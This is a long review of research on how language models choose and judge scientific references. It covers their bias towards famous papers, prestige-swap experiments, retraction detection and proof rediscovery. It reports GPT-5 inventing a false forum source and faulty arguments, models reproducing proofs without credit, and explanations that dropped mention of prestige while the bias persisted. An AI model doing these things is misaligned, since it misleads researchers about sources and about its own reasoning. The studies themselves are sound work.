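*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of which papers a model cites from memory. The researchers hid the references in the text of papers from four AI conferences and asked GPT-4, without a search tool, to suggest what belonged there. The papers came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists. Its suggestions resembled the human references but favoured highly cited papers more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same bias, though all three models are now long out of date.

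Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) extended the test beyond computer science in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. For each paper, they asked for as many relevant references as its own list contained, 274,951 in all.

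About 43% of the references GPT-4o produced matched a real publication. Of these, roughly 90% were among the most-cited 10% for their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the human reference lists. At those rates, a publication in the top 1% is about 500 times as likely to be referenced as one in the bottom 90%.

Checking which references exist could explain part of this. A model can reproduce a famous title more accurately than an obscure one, so discarding the references that don't exist will raise the average fame of the rest. The researchers therefore made a stricter comparison. If 10 of the 25 suggestions for a paper were real, for example, they compared those with only the 10 most-cited works in the paper's own reference list. The model's suggestions still had more citations. Whether the model prefers other papers or garbles a neglected paper's title,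 the user gets no usable reference to the neglected paper.

Newer models have the same tendency. Naser's March 2026 audit checked references that models gave from memory. The median citation count of the references that existed ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, compared with medians of between 50 and 100 for the four fields. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and a model following either instruction should return well-cited work.

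Papers that are free to read were also overrepresented. They made up 77 to 92% of each model's real references, compared with about 50 to 55% of the published literature. Models presumably learn more about papers whose full text is on the open web, so a paywall may make a paper harder for a model to cite from memory as well as harder to find by searching.

Models that invent fewer references may also favour better-known papers. In the audit, GPT-5 mini invented the fewest references, and its real ones had a median of 1,036 citations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the most, and its real ones had a median of 362. A model can avoid inventing references by citing only papers whose details it can reproduce reliably, which are mostly famous ones.

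A common way of catching made-up references also favours well-known papers. Naser suggests keeping only the references that at least three models give independently. About 96% of such titles were real, compared with 16.5% of titles that only one model gave. This filter is sensible for someone who wants a safe reference list, but it would remove any real paper that only one model gave.

Live search reduces models' reliance on memory but doesn't end it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the full reference details of 931 papers, giving them each paper's title and first one or two authors. The models got 92.7% of the details right for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when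 they can search.

That seems partly right. GPT-5 didn't search for 12% of the popular papers and still got most of their details correct. But databases may also hold poorer records for new papers, and better search clearly helps. Gemini 3 Flash lost only about 10 points between popular and recent papers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 39. The test named the paper each time, so it measures whether a model can cite an obscure paper properly, rather than whether the model would suggest that paper unprompted.

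### Choosing among papers in view

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, designed an experiment in August 2026 to isolate the choice among papers from the search that finds them. It had four steps:

1. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations.
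2. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years at random, and hid the venues and citation counts.
3. For each of 120 prompts, they drew a panel of 30 papers at random and asked a model to write a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of them.
4. They counted each paper's citations and compared the totals with what the model would have produced by choosing the same number of papers from the same panels at random.

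A model that uses its full allowance makes 1,200 citations, an average of ten per paper. If it chose at random, the twelve most-cited papers (a tenth of the collection) would receive 15.6% of all citations by chance. In the experiment, the top twelve received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model. The highest share is about 30 citations per paper, which is close to the maximum because a typical paper appeared in only about 30 panels.

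Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers completely uncited. Suppose a paper appears in 30 panels and has a one-in-three chance of a citation each time. The probability that it never gets one is

(2/3)³⁰ ≈ 0.000005

or about 1 in 190,000. The models were therefore passing over particular papers consistently.

All eleven models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tended to cite the same papers. For each model, the researchers measured how much more or less often than chance it cited each paper. The average correlation between two models on this measure was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for noise. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company. Of the papers that appeared in the panels, 19% were not cited by any model.

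The models tended to favour papers on core methods over papers on applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" ranked near the top and a paper on 3D object detection near the bottom.

Two further tests traced the preference to what the papers were about. When other models reworded every title and abstract, GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed, so it wasn't just matching memorised phrases. When the researchers moved each title and abstract to another paper's place in the experiment, with that paper's invented authors, year and panels, the preference moved with the text.

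This is a bias towards certain papers, but it may not be the Matthew effect. The models may have recognised well-cited papers from their content, even after rewording. Or they may all favour text that reads like a citable paper, whether or not the paper is well known. Alemohammad and colleagues leave the question open. Either way, the models would tend to choose the same papers over an unusual or narrowly applied one each time.

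### Is the shared preference a mistake?

The models might agree because some of the papers are better to cite. To check, the researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight experts in the field, with the same panels and the same limit of ten citations. On these prompts, the experts' top twelve papers received 18.9% of their citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from random choice, while the models' top twelve received 24.5 to 31.9%. The random figure is higher than before because luck matters more with fewer prompts.

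The experts had only picked papers, while the models had also written an article based on theirs. The researchers therefore reran the models, asking only for a list, and the concentration was just as strong.

The comparison with experts is fairly weak because one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The experts' combined choices also showed almost no consistency between one half of the prompts and the other, so even this person does not seem to have favoured the same papers each time. Someone with firm views about the subject probably would have. The inconsistency may reflect haste, or a task so loose that almost any ten papers would do. The experiment is convincing evidence that the models share a preference, but much weaker evidence that the preference is wrong.

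### Why a second assistant adds little

Someone worried that one model favours certain papers might ask several models and combine their answers. Alemohammad and colleagues used the overlap between reference lists to calculate how much this would help. Two lists of ten papers drawn at random from 120 would share 10 × 10 / 120 ≈ 0.83 papers on average. Two lists by the same model shared about half a paper more, and combining models is meant to remove this excess.

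Part of the excess comes from preferences that all the models share, and part from preferences peculiar to each model. If a different model might write each list, two lists always have the shared preferences in common. They have a peculiar preference in common only when the same model wrote both, which happens 1/L of the time in an even mixture of L models. The fraction of the excess that remains is therefore roughly

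S + P/L

where S is the shared fraction, P is the peculiar fraction, and S + P = 1. The correlations between models suggest that S is about 0.7. With eleven models, that leaves 0.7 + 0.3/11 ≈ 0.73. The researchers measured 72%. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the figure below 0.7.

They then looked for the best possible mixture, letting some models count for more than others. This mixture used only the three least selective of the eleven models and still left about 55% of the excess. The best single model left 60%, so most of the reduction came from choosing a less selective model and little came from combining models.

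*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, an experiment described below, offers some support from a wider range of subjects. When two models each chose one paper from the same ten, across 25 topics in computer science, they agreed 44% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some of that agreement surely reflects good judgement, because each question was specific and some papers answered it better than others.

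### Repeated rounds and the limits of the test

People will use these models many times, and some of what the models write will enter the literature. To simulate this, Alemohammad and colleagues ran eight of the models for eleven more rounds. After each round, they added to each model's pool the 120 papers it had written. By the final round the pool held 1,440 papers, of which the original 120 were real. Panels contained 2.4 real papers on average.

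As real papers became rarer, the models cited them more often when they appeared, from 33% of appearances at the start to 63% by the end. But real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to under 16%, and the chance that a particular real paper would be cited in response to a given prompt fell from 8.2% to 1.3%.

The first of these figures could rise without any change in the models' preferences. If a model prefers real papers, a real paper's strongest competition comes from other real papers, and later panels contained fewer of them. The researchers checked this within single rounds and found that the same real paper tended to do better in panels that happened to contain fewer other real papers. They don't attribute the whole rise to this, because later model-written papers were also less likely to get cited than earlier ones.

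The models agreed much less on the model-written papers (a correlation of 0.20) than on the real ones (0.68). This might be a hint that their shared preference comes partly from what they learned about real papers in training, although the model-written papers may also differ from one another in fewer ways.

These rounds don't test the feedback loop that drives the Matthew effect, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in later panels. In a search tool that ranks partly by citation count, a citation would make the paper more likely to appear in later results.

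The experiment also covered only one topic. Every paper had at least 50 citations, so the results can't show how a model treats a paper that has none. A forgotten paper might do worse than these if models respond to what they have learned about a paper's fame, or about as well if they respond only to the abstract.

The effect also depended on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. Asking an assistant for a long list may therefore be a simple way to reduce the effect, though it means more reading.

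### When the model can see who is famous

Search tools usually give the model a paper's venue, authors and citation count along with its abstract. In September 2026, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues tested how much these details affect which paper a model recommends (*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, 2026). They wrote 250 questions about computer science and asked eight models to recommend one of ten candidate papers for each. They then swapped these details between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, left every title and abstract unchanged, and asked again.

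The recommendation changed 39.2% of the time. It changed less often with the strongest models (22% for GPT-5.4, 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 27% for Gemini 3 Flash) and 63% of the time with Llama 3.1, a small open model. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question.

Random variation would not explain the shift in which papers the models chose, however:

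| True standing of the paper | Share of candidates | Share of picks, true details | Share of picks, swapped details |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| New (2024–2026) | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

With the true details, high-ranking papers received far more than their share of picks. After the swap, every group received close to its share, so the false details roughly cancelled whatever advantage the content of the high-ranking papers had. The swap is better evidence of the Matthew effect than the blinded experiment because it changed only the signs of status.

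The effect was much smaller when the researchers inflated the details of middling papers and left the other papers unchanged. The models picked the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, against the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. It would therefore be hard to get the better models to pick a mediocre paper just by making it look prestigious.

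In a preliminary test, venue had the strongest influence, followed by the authors' h-indexes (a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). Citation counts mattered less, and institutions hardly mattered. The test used three small models, so this ranking may not hold for stronger ones. If it does, a good result in a minor journal will be at a disadvantage even when the assistant has found it.

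### Telling the model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues also tried two corrective instructions. In the mild one, they told the model to judge only the technical contribution and disregard fame, institutions, h-indexes and citation counts. In the strong one, they told it to ignore all signals of prestige and judge only by the abstract. Without either instruction, 44.2% of recommendations across all eight models changed after the swap, compared with 41.9% with the mild instruction and 31.4% with the strong one.

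The mild instruction seems to have backfired on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rates rose by 2.4 to 4.8 points. None of the increases is statistically significant alone, but the combined increase is (p = 0.02), so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The main part of the instruction doesn't mention venues, which may be one reason it did so little good.

The strong instruction affected the models' explanations more than their recommendations. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% without a correction to 7.6% with the strong instruction, but the recommendations still changed almost a third of the time. A user who reads the explanation to check for this bias could easily conclude that it has gone.

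A more dependable remedy would be to remove the prestige details before the model chooses and restore them afterwards. This would stop the model from responding to them, but it might not spread attention much more widely, because the models in the August experiment had no genuine prestige details and still converged on the same papers.

Both experiments used models that are now behind the best available, and Jinadu and colleagues ran the three strongest without extended reasoning. Newer models could favour well-known papers more or less than these did. The strongest models were the least sensitive to prestige, but in the August experiment the lightest and oldest models came closest to choosing at random.

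### Do models prefer old papers or new ones?

The research on this seems contradictory. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), a study of bias in how models select references, earlier experiments showed that models strongly favour recent papers. But in *Citing Less Critically* (September 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that models cite older papers than human authors do.

Liu and colleagues took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and removed each sentence that contained a citation. They showed six models the sentences on either side and asked them to write the missing sentence with the same number of real references. This produced nearly 64,000 comparisons between a human author's choice and a model's.

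The age difference was largest for contrasting citations, where the sentence disagrees with earlier work or claims to improve on it. The papers human authors cited for this were about two and a quarter years old on average, and the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. The models also favoured well-cited papers. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose references had more than four times as many citations as the human ones. This citation gap was much smaller for contrasting citations, where two models chose less-cited papers than humans did.

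The models' training ended before the conference papers appeared, so they could not know the newest work. Because this might explain the age difference, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024. The age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for other citations, so the training cut-off doesn't fully explain why the gap is larger for contrasting citations. The comparison doesn't show how much of the overall age difference the cut-off causes.

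Invented references explain most of the apparent contradiction with the earlier work. In the test with 10,000 papers, Algaba and colleagues found that the bias towards recent work came from references that did not exist. The real references had the same median publication year as the human ones. Naser also found that invented references were more recent, with an average age of 10.5 years, compared with 11.7 for real ones. Liu and colleagues dropped any reference that they could not match to a real publication, so invented references could not make their models' citations look more recent.

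The two studies also compared the models with very different human authors. Researchers in language technology mostly cite papers that are two or three years old, so a model that cites slightly older, established papers seems biased towards old work. The other study's 10,000 papers came from all fields and two decades, and their reference lists went back much further. Compared with those lists, GPT-4o cited less work from before 2000, more from 2000 to 2012, and less from the most recent years. When models answer from memory, they seem to favour papers from a middle period, which are old enough to have been mentioned often in other documents and recent enough to be widely available online. This is nearly the opposite of the "missing middle" that Poe and Dryer describe in AI-written literature reviews.

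Neither result suggests that models bring back forgotten work. The "older" papers in Liu and colleagues' contrasting citations were only about four to six years old. The shortage of references from before 2000 is more relevant to findings lost for decades.

The models were also less critical than human authors. Between 11 and 17% of their sentences contrasted with the work they cited, compared with 19% of the human authors' sentences. This could leave a finding neglected if it refutes an accepted one, because a model that cites work in support where a human author would have disagreed is unlikely to mention the refutation. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search made almost no difference to its tone, but the researchers didn't test whether it made the references newer or less famous.

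In one respect, the models cite more widely than people do. Among the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through a network of co-authors, 7 to 10% of those chosen by humans were to their own work or a direct collaborator's, compared with less than 2% of those chosen by the models. A model may therefore be somewhat more likely to cite a good paper by a stranger, as long as it was exposed to that paper. Authors also decide which suggestions to keep, and *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scientists who adopt these tools cite more books and more new, less-cited work.

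## Can AI tell a neglected good finding from one that was rightly ignored?

If AI assistants stopped favouring famous papers, they would return many more obscure ones, most of them not worth reading. A useful assistant would also have to pick out the valuable ones. This is difficult because valuable papers are probably so rare among obscure ones that even an accurate assistant would mostly pick the wrong papers.

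Suppose 1 obscure paper in 1,000 is valuable, and an AI judge is right 95% of the time about valuable and worthless papers alike. These numbers are invented. Out of 100,000 obscure papers, 100 are valuable, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 papers. The share of flagged papers that are valuable is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

The judge still helps, since a reader would need to read about 54 flagged papers to find a valuable one, instead of 1,000. If a second judge were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, about 27% of the papers flagged by both would be valuable. But AI models tend to prefer the same papers, so their mistakes probably overlap and a second model would help less.

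Even real warning signs can flag mostly papers that are not later retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) examined about 10.5 million biomedical papers. Journals later retracted 0.83% of those that cited three or four already retracted works, compared with 0.035% of those that cited none. The rate was more than 20 times as high for papers citing three or four retracted works, yet over 99% of them were not retracted.

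### Novelty and disruption

One way to avoid relying on a model's opinion is to calculate a paper's importance from citation data. *SciNet* (Shao, Xu and Li, 2026) used two citation-based measures to test eight search systems on an index of 269 million papers.

Their measure of novelty looks at every pair of works in a paper's reference list and asks how often other papers cite the two together, compared with what is normal for the field. A paper scores as novel if at least some of its pairs are very unusual. Their measure of disruption looks at later papers instead:

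D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, and Nⱼ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references. If 30 later papers fall in the first group and 10 in the second, D = (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. A high D suggests that the paper has replaced the work it was based on.

For each narrow subfield, the researchers took the 50 papers with the best score on each measure as the right answers, then asked each system for 50 papers. The best recall was 1.47% for novelty and 4.71% for disruption, which is an average of less than one of the 50 most novel papers and between two and three of the 50 most disruptive.

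The disruption and novelty formulas don't establish that a paper is groundbreaking, so Shao and colleagues go too far in concluding that every system missed over 95% of "truly groundbreaking papers". A paper with a single citation gets the highest possible disruption score, 1, if the citing paper cites none of the first paper's references. Without a minimum number of citations, the top 50 could include papers that hardly anyone used. A paper with no citations has no disruption score, because the formula becomes 0/0. Its novelty can still be calculated from its reference list, but an unusual list may be a sign of carelessness or originality.

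The low recall is also weak evidence about the systems' judgement, because they searched by topic, read what they found, and could not easily have calculated either score. It does show that asking a search tool for the "most novel" papers in a field is unlikely to return the ones with the most unusual references.

In one example, the researchers asked for the most disruptive papers on direct preference optimization, a way to train language models on people's preferences. A search with GPT-4o returned new preprints with no citations, which the researchers criticised as unproven. The criticism is fair if the user wants papers that have already changed the field, but a tool for finding neglected work must be able to return papers with no citations.

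### Predicting late recognition

A more direct test would be to predict which ignored papers scientists will later recognise. In 2015 Ke and colleagues wrote that existing citation models could not do this, because in all of them a paper either gains citations early or never gains many. Researchers have since looked for other early signs.

A citation in a patent may be a sign that a neglected finding is good. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* compared articles from *Science* and *Nature* that scientists recognised late with articles they recognised at once. The late ones had a stronger and longer influence on technology, and in more recent years patents cited them sooner after publication. But articles in those two journals are far from obscure, and the comparison left out articles that scientists never recognised. A tool would need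 to tell those apart from the ones that will be recognised late.

Another candidate is the group of gap-opening papers that Kedrick and colleagues identified, which link concepts in a way that leaves a gap for others to fill. These papers had 6.1% fewer citations than ordinary papers after five years, the same number after about eight, and 31.4% more after 20. One was the 1991 paper that introduced optical coherence tomography, a way of imaging the layers of the eye. The technique took more than a decade to become standard among eye doctors.

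However, the sign is a weak way to choose papers. If about 1% of ordinary papers reach the most-cited 1%, the 57% advantage of gap-opening papers means that about 1.6% of them do, so someone who picked all of them would be wrong more than 98% of the time. Kedrick and colleagues also studied papers whose outcomes were already known, rather than making forecasts and waiting to see if they were right.

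*Interpretable XGBoost-SHAP machine learning model for identifying scientific breakthroughs* (Sheng, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictive model built with a dataset of papers that won Nobel or Lasker prizes. Li, Ma and Feng used sleeping beauties as their examples of breakthroughs. Both machine-learning approaches learn from work that scientists eventually recognised. A model trained this way will either learn nothing from a good paper that is still unrecognised or treat it as an example of failure.

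A model trained to predict citations may also learn to favor popular subjects. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) found that the features inside a language model that helped predict a paper's citations included whether it was a survey, whether it concerned popular technologies such as cloud computing, and how much academic jargon it used. A neglected paper on an unpopular subject would score badly on these features however good it was.

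Some late recognition may be luck, and therefore impossible to predict. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulated scientists who chose references partly at random, and some of the simulated papers took off after ten quiet years. Ke and colleagues shuffled real citations and found that chance poorly explains the most extreme sleeping beauties. It could still account for many mild ones.

### Influence without citations

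Citation counts also miss papers whose ideas spread without credit. A team led by Aaron Gerow at the University of Chicago developed a way to measure this uncredited influence from the text of papers, and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. University of Chicago Magazine's *A new model reveals forgotten influencers and “sleeping beauties” of science* describes how it works.

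The method uses a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a topic. Gerow's team trained it on JSTOR, a large archive of academic publications, and followed how the words in each topic changed over time. The model then estimates how later writing would have differed if a paper had never existed. The bigger the difference, the greater the paper's "discursive influence".

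For example, suppose a biology paper introduces the terms "signals" and "noise" to describe cells, and later papers gradually adopt them. The model could rate the first paper as influential even if few of the later ones cited it.

By this measure, scientists who kept publishing in one field received more citations than their effect on the discussion would suggest. Discoveries that crossed between fields had an unusually large effect but received fewer citations, probably because the people using them had few ties to the discoverer. Papers that crossed between fields are therefore a good place to look for work that deserves more credit.

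The measure is better at finding uncredited papers than unread ones, because a paper nobody read cannot have changed how anyone wrote. It also measures influence rather than truth, and a mistaken idea can change a field's language as much as a correct one.

Where a citation appears can also be a clue. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) compared citation counts with another measure of influence and classified 1.76% of papers as undercited and 7.04% as overcited. Citations of the undercited papers appeared more often in results sections, where researchers usually cite a paper to compare its results with their own. But this clue too exists only for papers that have been cited.

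### Do assistants notice retractions?

AI models often fail to recognise retracted papers, even though these should be the easiest bad papers to identify because journals have formally withdrawn them and the withdrawal is on record. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of attention online. Without a web search, the models classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted.

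Assistants that can search do better, but not reliably. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the retracted one, then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight articles. Three research tools (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did not get all five right for any article. The scoring was strict, and a vague warning such as "heavily criticized" counted as wrong.

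AI research tools differ in whether they flag retracted papers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, the librarian Aaron Tay asked several tools a question based on the title of one retracted paper. Elicit, some deep research agents and an Ai2 tool flagged the retraction, while SciSpace, Undermind and two others summarised the paper without mentioning it.

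The text of a paper and the notice of its retraction are often in different places. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for retracted papers in a public collection of scientific papers used to train language models. He found about 12,200, roughly a third of those he searched for, and for 79% of those he found, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

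Gracia also tested whether models use such a notice when they have one, but with corrected passages of European Union law rather than retracted papers. When five models saw the original and corrected versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When the versions were dated and labelled to show which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. Gracia's company sells related tools, and an AI model made most of the study's judgements, but neither is likely to explain so large a difference.

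Retractions therefore seem fairly easy to handle, because a search tool can check a database and label retracted papers before the model reads them. OpenAlex already marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up there. For neglected findings, though, these labels solve only a small part of the problem. Journals usually retract a paper after somebody has examined it closely, and obscure papers get little scrutiny, so a bad one may have no retraction or published refutation for an assistant to find.

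### Judging the work itself

Without a label, the assistant must judge whether the study was sound. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested this with 1,858 experiments from well-regarded machine-learning papers. They made a second version of each with one serious flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than another. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text.

Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder design in 77.9% of pairs, counting a pair only if it chose correctly in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. But a researcher who has found an obscure paper doesn't have a flawed copy to compare it with. When Opus 5 scored each design alone, it gave the sounder one the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had removed the easiest pairs, and reviewers judged about 14% of the pairs invalid, so Opus 5's true ability is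 probably somewhat higher.

Even so, this is far below the 95% in the invented example. A judge that was right 69% of the time about both good and bad papers would raise the share of valuable papers from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 450 among those it picked.

The models tended to choose flawed designs that gave more detail or followed common practice, which could also put old papers at a disadvantage. A short 1950s paper with an unusual method could look worse than a recent one with a long methods section and a serious error.

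Telling the models that one of the two designs had a flaw helped considerably, and naming the type of flaw helped more. But when Thelwall asked models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors", one model reported them in at least 97% of the articles in every journal. He checked 30 articles by hand and found only two where the claimed error was plausible and serious. If a model finds fault with nearly every article, asking it what is wrong with a paper tells a user almost nothing about whether the paper is bad.

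Some flaws are easier to catch. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), every model tested noticed that a paper on gesture recognition had not kept its training and test data properly separate, but the test covered only that paper. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on 150 medical trials and found that they could not reliably detect missing information or flawed methods. *Kurate* (2026) describes a system that also checks a trial's registration and protocol, which should make the judgement easier, but many old studies have neither.

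Models may also appear to judge evidence well because they have found an expert's judgement of it. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four agents on medical questions already answered by recent reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The agents scored between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1 when they could find the review, but between 0.32 and 0.57 on a subset of questions with the review hidden. They were open models run on a laptop, and their limited number of steps may explain part of the drop. But a neglected finding is unlikely to have a recent expert review, so the lower scores are more relevant.

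### Why old findings need new tests

Even a careful reader can't establish from a paper alone that its result is true. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that when researchers repeated studies from 164 social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018, only 49% of the papers replicated, and the average effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Older work might replicate more or less often, but there is no good reason to trust it more.

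Smaller effects also require larger studies to detect. A study needs about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.10. Checking a strong effect from a small old study may therefore require a much larger study.

The lack of a refutation is weak evidence for an old finding, because perhaps nobody has tried to repeat it. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026), which failed to confirm a published way of predicting what temperatures people prefer, points out that journals favour new positive results over replications.

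AI could help researchers decide what to test first. In the final round of a forecasting competition, 15 teams used automated methods to predict which of 41 health claims would hold up when tested again. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, 61% of the claims that the teams rated highest held up, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. Only eight teams did better than a forecast of 50% for every claim. The competition was also much easier than searching obscure papers, because nearly half of the claims held up.

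If the original data survive, a model can also check the analysis with little effort. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had language models reanalyse 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. But the Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, and the share is probably lower for work several decades old. Reanalysing the same data also cannot show whether the effect would appear in a new experiment.

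Some revived findings hold up when they are tested again. One sleeping beauty that the Chicago team's model detected was a 1947 paper in which the physicist Philip Wallace calculated how electrons would move through graphene, a single layer of graphite. Nobody could check this directly at the time, but when physicists later isolated graphene, they found that its electrons behaved much as he had calculated.

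Some revived findings fail when tested in patients. In 2005 researchers reported that chloroquine, an old malaria drug, stopped the first SARS virus from infecting monkey cells. In 2020 this result became one of the reasons to try chloroquine and its close relative hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19. Large randomised trials then found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The 2005 paper had not been forgotten, and its result may well be correct for monkey cells. An assistant that retrieved it in 2020 and summarised it accurately could still have misled a doctor about what would help a patient.

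## When does AI hide earlier work by reproducing it without credit?

An AI research assistant can bring a neglected result back into use but leave the original paper forgotten. This happens when the model gives the result without its source and the user assumes the result is new. Feng and colleagues encountered this in their study of Erdős problems and call it "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without acknowledging the source.

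AI can reproduce earlier work without credit because training keeps no record of which document each idea came from. A model can learn an argument from a paper without learning to connect it with the author's name. This is probably more likely with neglected papers, because few other documents connect their results with their authors. The model may also omit a reference if the user asks only for a proof.

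An old result can also look new because the model derived it without having seen it, or because the model or its user searched for earlier work and missed it. The explanations can overlap, since a model can reproduce a proof from its training data and then fail to find the paper it came from. Which ones apply matters a great deal for judging whether anyone behaved badly, but the original paper stays forgotten in every case.

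### Clique-avoiding codes

In the best-documented example, computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. Bubeck and colleagues published the pair's account as "a cautionary tale".

The problem starts with n points and lines between some of them. A clique is a pattern in which two or more of the points are all joined to one another and there are no other lines. A parity check counts the lines between certain chosen pairs of points, and it catches a pattern if the count is odd. The goal is to catch every possible clique with as few checks as possible. With three points, one check that counts the lines between all three pairs is enough, because any single line gives 1 and the triangle gives 3, which are both odd.

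An easy argument shows that n checks are always enough. There are fewer than 2ⁿ cliques, and n random checks miss each one with probability 1/2ⁿ. On average, they miss fewer than one clique, so some choice of n checks must catch them all. Guruswami and Gopalan wanted to know whether fewer checks would be enough.

GPT-5 first answered that n was essentially the best possible, and gave a series of faulty arguments for this. In one, it claimed that one of the two researchers had asked the question on an online forum and received the answer n. Both claims were false. When the researchers challenged another argument, GPT-5 gave a correct and elegant proof of a different bound: any solution needs at least n/2 checks, rounded down. The proof used the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result about polynomial equations. The researchers then found, without GPT-5's help, a way to catch every clique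 with exactly that many checks, which settled the question.

They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same answer in a short paper nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. When GPT-5 Pro later received the question in a new conversation, it gave the right answer and cited the theorem in Alon's paper.

The new prompt asked whether the model knew anything about the question, which is closer to a request for literature than the original prompt was. That may be why the model produced the reference, though chance or the use of GPT-5 Pro could also explain the difference. A model that gives no source for a proof may still be able to name one.

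Guruswami and Gopalan's half of the answer was also a rediscovery, but their construction differed from Alon's, as one would expect from people who had not seen his paper. GPT-5's half looks much more like reproduction, though the evidence isn't conclusive. On other attempts, GPT-5 set the problem up correctly but proved only weaker bounds, which could reflect imperfect memory or real derivation.

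### How to tell reproduction from rediscovery

The best evidence that a model did not copy a result is that the model could not have seen it. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, tested GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about gradient descent, a method of searching for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how long the steps can be if each one must bring no more improvement than the one before. The first version included a proof that any step size up to 1/L meets this condition, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. The second version raised the limit to 1.75/L, which is the largest possible.

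Bubeck gave the model only the first version, and in about 17 minutes it proved a limit of 1.5/L. The paper was too recent to be in the training data, and the model's reasoning log contained no web search. Its proof was quite different from the one in the second version, and if the model had copied that version, it would have had no obvious reason to stop at 1.5/L.

Most cases are harder to settle because the earlier paper came out before training ended. A log can then show which pages the model opened, but not what it had learned in training. So Feng and colleagues could not rule out training as the source of Aletheia's rediscoveries, even after searching its logs.

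Similarity between two proofs is better evidence when the proof is unusual. Suppose copying and independent derivation seem equally likely at first, and a model that copied would give the same proof 90% of the time. If the proof is so natural that a model working independently would also find it 30% of the time, a match raises the chance of copying to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

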